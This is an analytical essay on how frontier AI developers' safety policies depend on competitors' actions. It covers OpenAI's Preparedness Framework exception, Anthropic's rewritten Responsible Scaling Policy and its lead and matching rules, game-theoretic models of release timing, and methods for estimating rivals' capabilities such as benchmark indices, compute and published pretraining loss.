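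Branwen suggested in the LessWrong debate that second place might even be good business. On this view, the market perhaps has room for a leader and a close second, and everyone else gives up because a newcomer who spent $10 billion on a rival model would face price cuts or improvements that the other two had held back. Other members were sceptical, and one asked why such a market would not end up with a single winner, guessing that large customers might keep the second company alive to avoid a monopoly.

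But the company that waits loses sales and probably some of the best researchers, and it has less say over the standards the industry adopts. It also has to hope that the leader is careful.

How much influence a company loses by staying behind the frontier is disputed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a responsible company can move others towards better practices, and that it has more influence when it leads. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field and, in a footnote, that setting an example still works to some extent from behind.

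The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) builds on that concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company has less excuse for racing to the front if it can set an example from second place or joint first. He also thinks the standards Anthropic is setting are still woefully inadequate, so the extra speed isn't worth it. He likes the recruiting trick but cautions that candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

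Anthropic's history supports Mowshowitz. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. But Anthropic was close behind the leaders, and a company two years behind would have fewer candidates to send back with messages.

### Six months ahead

To use invented numbers, suppose developer A has an unreleased model at capability level 6, while developer B is at level 0 and gains one level a month, so B will need six months to catch up. A can release its model now and earn an extra $100 million for each month that no one else has a model as good, or it can wait until B releases a level 6 model.

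If B's pace is fixed, A's release does not change when B's later models arrive. By waiting six months, A loses the extra earnings from that period but gains more time for testing, and the public has six fewer months in which someone might misuse the model.

If A's release brought B ideas and investors that raised B's pace to 1.5 levels a month, B would match A in four months instead of six and reach level 12 in month 8 instead of month 12. A would therefore give up less by waiting, and its waiting would benefit everyone else more.

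| | B's pace is fixed | B speeds up after A's release |
|---|---|---|
| What A loses by waiting | $600 million | $400 million |
| Extra time for A to test | 6 months | 6 months |
| B reaches level 12 if A releases now | Month 12 | Month 8 |
| B reaches level 12 if A waits | Month 12 | Month 12 |

The last figure is optimistic, because B's release in month 6 might attract the same investors. B would then speed up and reach level 12 in month 10, and A would have gained two months instead of four. Something like this happened in 2022. Amodei was probably right that a striking chatbot would start a race, but OpenAI's chatbot started one anyway.

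Under either assumption, B releases the first model of this kind to the public, with whatever safeguards B has chosen. If B is careless, A's extra testing doesn't make B's model safer. If A released first with good safeguards, customers might at least come to expect them, but B's careless version would also come out earlier if B sped up.

### When everyone wants to be second

The example assumes that B is happy to go first. Suppose instead that A and B have equally good models and each would like the other to release first. Their payoffs for one month might be these, with A's first:

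| | B releases | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A does better by waiting if B releases, and by releasing if B waits. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the two are alike and cannot agree on who should go first, each releases with probability one-half in equilibrium, so there is a 25% chance that nobody releases that month. With five developers in the same position, the chance rises to 42%.

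The standoff lasts longer when going first is less attractive. If the payoff from releasing is 1.2 instead of 2, two developers who look only a month ahead will each release with a probability of 10% each month, and the first release will take about five months on average. If the payoff is less than 1, neither will ever go first.

This standoff is less safe than it may sound, because A and B are holding back only their releases. Throughout it, both can truthfully say that they are not advancing the public frontier. But both have good reason to keep building, since a better hidden model will earn more once the other has gone first. They can also use their hidden models internally, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If each gains a level a month, a five-month standoff ends with the public receiving five levels of progress at once, instead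 of in steps that would have given security teams and regulators time to adapt.

A single developer that prefers to be first can end such a standoff, and the commercial rewards make it likely that such a developer will exist. Hidden racing is harder to stop because a promise would have to cover what companies build and use internally, which competitors cannot check by trying out a product. Anthropic's lead rule and its 14-day wait both cover internal work in part.

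## AI safety policies that depend on what competitors do

AI companies have also made parts of their safety policies depend on what competitors do. These policies set out the protection a model needs before the company builds or releases it. Some clauses let a company lower that protection when a competitor is careless. Others require it to hold back when its competitors are far behind or are being careful themselves.

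### Permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI promises not to deploy one without sufficient safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so it needs safeguards during development as well. In April 2025 the company announced an exception, which appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

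1. rigorously confirms that the risk has really changed,
2. acknowledges publicly that it is making an adjustment,
3. judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is a threshold rule triggered by a competitor's release. OpenAI would learn of a release almost immediately, but it might need weeks to find out how good the competitor's safeguards were.

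Before 2026, a footnote in Anthropic's policy contained a looser version of this condition. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. The weakness of this version is that Anthropic could act on a forecast, which can set off a false alarm, as the British Admiralty's forecast of German shipbuilding did in 1909.

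Google DeepMind left itself the most freedom. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some measures benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers take them, so its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

| | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic (before 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A competitor passes a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Other developers do not adopt similar measures |
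| Conditions | The four above | Acknowledge the overall risk and lobby for regulation | None stated |
| Lowest level allowed | Just above the competitor's | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI is required to announce any use of its exception, and it does not appear to have announced one. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, responded to the new framework by warning that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI's fourth condition seems to address that worry, since it forbids OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer.

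### When a careless rival makes caution pointless

All three clauses rely on the marginal-risk argument that a developer's unsafe system adds little danger once a rival's is already in the world.

The argument is strongest when the rival's mistake is permanent. Suppose a rival has published a model that will help anyone design a dangerous virus, and people have downloaded thousands of copies that nobody can take back. Suppose also that OpenAI has an equally capable model that refuses such requests but sometimes turns away honest biologists. Anyone it refuses can use the rival's model instead, so the refusals inconvenience the biologists and protect nobody. They may also drive customers to the rival, leaving OpenAI with less money for safety research and less influence over how governments respond.

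The example depends on the two models being equally capable. If OpenAI's model is better at biology, lowering its safeguards gives attackers help they could not get from the rival's model.

How much a second unsafe model adds to the total danger also depends on the kind of risk. An attacker needs only one model, so one unsafe model can substitute for another. But a company could also lose control of its own model, and a rival's unsafe model does not remove that risk. Let b be the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe and m the chance that the company's own system does. If the two are independent, the company's system adds m(1 − b) to the total chance of catastrophe. If both chances are 5%, it adds 4.75 percentage points, compared with 5 if the rival did not exist. Even if the rival's system carried a 50% risk, the company's would still add 2.5 points.

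Finally, the rival's risk has to be lasting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines marginal-risk analysis with reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and "unavoidably" is an important qualification. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a company can repair one that runs on its own servers, and a government can order the company to suspend access, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. If OpenAI has lowered its safeguards in the meantime, the government has two unsafe products to deal with, and the rival can cite OpenAI's conduct in its own defense.

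### Three developers at levels 9, 8 and 3

Suppose each developer's safeguards have a level from 0 to 10, and each level blocks another 10% of attempts at misuse. Developer A is at 9, B is at 8 and C is at 3. A and B have a clause like OpenAI's, while C has no safety policy. All three developers' models are equally capable.

Without C, the clause would have almost no effect. B could not use it, because A is more protective than B. A could argue that B's safeguards were not comparable to its own, but it would still have to stay above 8.

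Once C releases its model, A and B may both fall to 4. How far they can fall depends on C's level, even though they have careful policies and C has none. If C later drops to 1, they may drop to 2. If C improves to 7 instead, the four conditions don't require A and B to go back up.

So the requirement to stay more protective prevents A and B from undercutting C, or from undercutting each other all the way to zero. It does not prevent either of them from giving up half its protection. For that, one has to rely on OpenAI's third condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether A and B can meet it depends on what attackers do:

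| What attackers do | Attempts that succeed at levels 9, 8 and 3 | At levels 4, 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All go straight to C | 70% | 70% |
| Each tries all three models, with independent chances | 78% | 95% |
| A third of them use each model, and none switch | 33% | 63% |

The marginal-risk argument holds exactly in the top row. In the bottom row, where attackers use whatever model they already have, lowering the safeguards nearly doubles the number of successful attacks. Real attackers are probably a mixture. Skilled ones will look for the weakest model, but lazy or impulsive ones may give up after a refusal.

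The order in which developers act matters too. In the middle row, if A falls from 9 to 4 while B stays at 8, successful attacks rise by 12 percentage points. If B then falls to 4, they rise by only about 5 more, so B has an easier case to make because A went first. A can also make its own case easier by falling one level at a time. Each step adds 2.4 points, which A might not consider meaningful, but the five steps together add 12. To apply the third condition honestly, a company would have to measure the increase from every developer's starting level and assume that other developers with the same clause will use it too.

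### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy, including the footnote and the promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It has revised the new policy four times, and version 3.4, from July, was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic ties its safety policy to what competitors do because it sees a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on every developer's actions. It argues that if a responsible developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the responsible one could no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence anyone.

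Part of Anthropic's explanation is plainly true, since a pause by Anthropic would not stop OpenAI. The rest is more doubtful because it covers only what other companies lose when a careful one drops out of the race, namely its example and its research. They would also face less pressure and have fewer of its ideas to copy. Amodei has acknowledged elsewhere that leading speeds up the whole field, so a pause by the leader should slow the field at least a little.

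The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The gap is widest for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal or misuse the model | Ambitious security research, and better testing of its safeguards | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use it to cause a catastrophe |
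| Insiders misuse it | Keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for trouble | A strong argument that not even the chief executive could get round the rules and do so |
| The model has dangerous goals | Systematic assessments of how it behaves | A strong argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

Anthropic can carry out most of its own plan by working hard, but to follow the industry recommendations it would need to reach a standard of safety, and might have to stop if it could not. It writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

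Even Anthropic's recommendations depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic suggests that developers need not guard their models against theft by one another if they are all under a credible safety regime. An industry-wide agreement would therefore be cheaper to comply with than the same standard adopted by one developer alone.

### Was the old promise unconditional?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He and others, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, have argued with Anthropic's defenders about whether the old promise was ever unconditional.

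Under a footnote in Anthropic's old policy, its safeguards could depend on what other developers did, and a member of Anthropic's staff cited that footnote in the company's defence. The commitment nevertheless sounded unconditional. In the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic called the policy "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. The new policy describes the old one as requiring safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

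The footnote is a weak defence of the change, though. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had done something dangerous or was about to. Anthropic said neither had happened yet, and it changed the rule in advance instead of using the exception. It was entitled to do so because it had always said it would revise the policy. But even a reader who had studied every footnote would have expected the promise to last until a competitor met one of those conditions.

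The timing also supports the critics' case. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have brought stricter duties. Anthropic may have had sincere reasons for changing the policy, but it did so just as the promise was about to become harder to keep.

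Anthropic's defenders reply that a promise the company would have had to break was worth little. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to sail past the Sirens. The comparison is apt, but the ropes helped Ulysses only because he could not untie them. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

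The policy may do the most good by influencing regulation. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, note that company frameworks like this one have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If that continues, Anthropic's recommendations could one day bind its competitors, even though Anthropic won't follow them alone. But lawmakers could just as easily copy the weaker commitments that Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

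The rewrite also added duties that do not depend on anyone else. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the marginal-risk argument, it must also:

- explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors,
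- show how the comparison affected its decision,
- set out the benefits of continuing, and
- describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. This procedure is better than OpenAI's because more people have to agree, but it lacks OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor. The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

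Anthropic did not need the marginal-risk argument for automated research in its August 2026 report, which rated the risk of catastrophe as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that part of the report and agreed.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The appendix to Anthropic's new policy again takes competitors into account. It describes three scenarios in which Anthropic will do more than its own plan requires. In two of them, Anthropic may have to delay. Those two scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

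| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost |
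| Anthropic's duty | Delay development and release as needed until it can make such an argument itself | Delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs | Make a significant effort to match the safeguard, without necessarily delaying |
| When the duty ends | When it can make the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | When it has matched them, as far as it can tell | No end stated |

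The lead rule turns Anthropic's recommendations for the industry into something close to a requirement on itself. When its competitors are all careful, Anthropic instead follows a matching rule, which applies to safety rather than capability and can only raise the company's standards. This gives a competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down an incentive to improve its own safeguards and show them publicly, because Anthropic must then catch up before continuing.

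The incentive fails if even one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic is A in the example above, at level 9, and C, at level 3, is about to have a highly capable model. The lead rule does not apply because C is close, and the matching rule does not apply because C cannot make a strong argument that it is safe. Anthropic would have to copy good ideas from B only if they were cheap enough. If B had the same policy, C would release it from the same duties.

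| Is a competitor close? | Are all the close ones safe? | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly not | | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk |
| Yes | Yes, on strong evidence | Yes, until it has matched them |
| Yes | At least one is not | No |
| Nobody knows | Nobody knows | No |

The third row describes the most dangerous of these situations, a close race with a reckless competitor. The omission there follows from Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, since it thinks pausing alone would do the least good in such a race.

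### Who has to prove what

The lead rule requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, so Anthropic is free to continue if it is uncertain about its rivals.

Clear evidence is especially hard to get because it has to cover every competitor. Suppose Anthropic had five serious competitors and gave each a 5% chance of reaching the threshold soon. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the five will reach it is 77%. If "clear" meant 90% (Anthropic gives no figure), each competitor's chance would have to be about 2% or less. Anthropic could therefore be well ahead of all five and still not be certain enough to meet its own rule's standard.

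The delay is also easier to end than to start. Starting it takes clear evidence, but it ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A rumour of a competitor's breakthrough might be enough to end it. By contrast, the naval powers in 1938 had to notify one another and wait three months before exceeding the old tonnage limit.

Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. It would then risk getting that evidence too late, as Teller feared would happen with the hydrogen bomb. Limiting the delay would reduce that risk. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait two months even if it thought there was a 50% chance that a competitor was close behind. It would gain two months of safety work, and would lose at most two months if the competitor turned out to be close.

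No outsider can enforce the rule as it stands. The policy requires a comparison with competitors only when Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument, so Anthropic could decide that it has no clear lead without having to explain why. Anthropic can also change the rule quickly. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so competitors could get no advance notice.

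Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) states that the appendix is not a complete list of reasons to pause, adding that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too to make its models safer. Anthropic said this had always been true but readers had found the wording unclear. The addition makes clear that the policy allows Anthropic to be more careful than its competitors, but it does not oblige the company to do anything.

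On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It did not have to show that its competitors were far behind. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

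### A threshold that moved, and then arrived

Both delay rules apply only once there is a highly capable model. Anthropic's definition covers a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The definition is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

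Anthropic has changed the second test twice:

| Version | Pace of progress required |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Twice that, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help |

The July change matters when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose more computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling that rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, which makes an 81-fold gain. Now suppose the actual gain stays at nine-fold but would have fallen to three-fold without help from AI. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years of three-fold gains multiply to nine-fold. This would have met the pace requirement in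 the April version, but it fails the July version because progress is no faster than before.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, rather than steady progress. But the change also means that the lead rule and the matching rule take effect later.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though it was uncertain.

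The lead rule requires that Anthropic have a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one, and that it have clear evidence about every competitor. Anthropic's announcement comes close to meeting the first requirement but gives no date for the models it refers to. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

If the rule does come into force, following it will be expensive for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's October filing for its share sale, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The capability that triggers the lead rule is therefore the one Anthropic tells investors it most needs. Amodei does write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

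Anthropic would also have to apply its definition to its competitors, and even applying it to itself has been difficult. Its August report estimated that AI progress at the company had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report, as Zinner notes. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

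Anthropic will have much less evidence when it judges OpenAI or Google than METR had for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to Anthropic's private data. The assessment leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's competitors have the same reason to withhold their own evidence.

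## How a developer can tell what a rival's AI can do

Anthropic's lead rule applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The company can test the models competitors have released, estimate how much computing power those competitors use, and study any training results they publish. These methods often give different results, and most don't cover models a competitor hasn't released.

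### How far apart are the developers?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Three of its results give a rough idea of the gap between OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models:

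| Model | Release | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 150.5 | 147 to 157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158 to 170 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Moonshot) | June 2026 | 150.1 | 147 to 156 |

Kimi K2.7 Code came out eight months after an OpenAI model with almost the same score. But OpenAI gained about 11 points in the six and a half months between two of its models, and at that rate the uncertainty in Kimi's score alone corresponds to more than five months of progress. The true lag could be about five to ten months. Both companies have released newer models since.

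In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared American models with those from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. To convert that gap into months, a developer would need to know how fast DeepSeek was improving at those tasks.

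The lead among American companies has changed. In a recent comment on the forum page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist separated Epoch's scores by company. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, after which it caught up and took the lead. A projection based on each company's pace in mid-2025 would have badly underestimated Anthropic.

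Estimates also disagree because testers choose different tests and settings. For example, Epoch ran GPT-5.5 Pro at a higher effort setting than GPT-5 Pro. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index draws on hundreds of tests, most of them private. The online notes *Epoch AI* warn against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's public ones, so 150 on one index may not mean the same as 150 on the other.

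### Released models and downloadable weights

A company can usually buy access to a competitor's new model on the day it comes out and run any test it likes. Private tests are better than public ones because the competitor may have trained its model on the public questions, intentionally or not.

A rival's product may not show what its underlying model can do. A competitor that tested Fable 5's hacking skills, for example, would mostly be testing the weaker model that answers hacking questions in its place.

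A developer can examine a rival's model much more closely if it can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It can then run the model on its own machines, remove its tendency to refuse requests, and train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The leading companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so this method works best on developers who are some way behind.

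### Chips and training compute

A rival's computing power is harder to hide than its models because it needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips bought from suppliers. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice it achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months.

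Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A co-founder of Anthropic added that many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

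Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to extra compute. Someone who assumes that methods have stood still will therefore overestimate the compute behind a powerful model. The opposite mistake, assuming that a rival with few chips must be far behind, is more dangerous for a company that is holding back, because the rival may have better methods.

There may be exceptions, however. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a rival's chips may be better evidence of how fast it can improve than of how good its current model is.

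How quickly a rival's AI advances also depends on how the rival uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making its models more capable and 19% on serving customers. A second company with the same number of chips could reverse those shares and advance much more slowly. The paper proposes that each company regularly publish how it divides its compute, and that an independent auditor check the figures.

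### Published training loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a new kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a large sample, then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%, and a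 loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, one of them unreleased, on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old pace and 15 months at the new one.

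A competitor can learn from this curve that OpenAI has sped up, but not why. AI may be improving OpenAI's research, in which case the new pace could continue or increase. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that two years of accumulated improvements arrived at once when it solved the problem. If so, the pace should slow again. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

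The acceleration does not appear in indices of test scores like Epoch's. METR's staff suggested in early December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. The first has an average loss of 0.90 and the second 0.69, which would put the second inside Pachocki's window even though it is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but each company also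 tests on its own private code. For now, outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss curve is falling.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve and several objections. The most important is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from his post, with scores on Anthropic's own index:

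| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points. A rival that tracked only OpenAI's loss would have missed almost all of that improvement.

Kaplan adds that a company can change its loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, which a follower could use to keep the leader waiting.

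### Alarms that come too late or too early

If a company's restraint depends on what a rival has released, the company will react late whenever the rival has a better model it hasn't released. GPT-4 was such a model in 2022, and in November 2026 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both had better models than the public could use. The last model on OpenAI's curve is unreleased and has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's chart shows three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

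METR's data give an idea of how much a delay in release matters. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year on the company's index. At that rate, keeping a model private for three months hides about 7 points of progress, the same as the gap between Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The rival may be using the model throughout. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the most severe risks may arise from internal use long before release, while outside testers have often seen only the finished model.

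A trigger can also fire too early, because a good test result may exaggerate what a model can do. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. If a competitor had promised to wait until OpenAI's loss fell below 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have released it from that promise despite being the weaker model.

Test scores can mislead in the same way. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks in familiar projects when they could use AI tools, although the models behind those tools did well on coding tests. The result would probably be different now because models have improved greatly, but the trial shows how poorly a test can represent real work. Part of the reason is that tests consist of neat tasks with answers a computer can check, while real work involves unwritten standards and a lot of context.

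It may be becoming more difficult to tell what a rival's AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

A company cannot correct its estimate of a rival's AI with a safety margin, because the rival may have hidden models or its scores may be inflated. The company should assume the rival is stronger than it looks to guard against the first error, and weaker to guard against the second. It needs evidence from inside the rival to make a better estimate.

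### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. They are to check the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, which gave six METR employees company computers, desks in its offices and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that this access is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can demand the removal of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with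 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including the AI safety organisations METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported that in early December the White House said Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor who visits occasionally may learn much less than one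 with employee-level access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants evaluators to see more than the public does. Some information would help criminals if published, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can study both and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer make specific claims about its safety, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove.

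Apollo has safety claims in mind, but the same method could tell a competitor what it needs to know for conditional restraint. A claim with a yes-or-no answer gives away much less than a score or a description of the model:

| Claim | What the evaluator would check | What a competitor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| We waited 14 days before using our new model in research | Records of internal use | Nothing about its abilities |
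| We spend under a fifth of our compute on new capabilities | Records of each computing job | The company's priorities |
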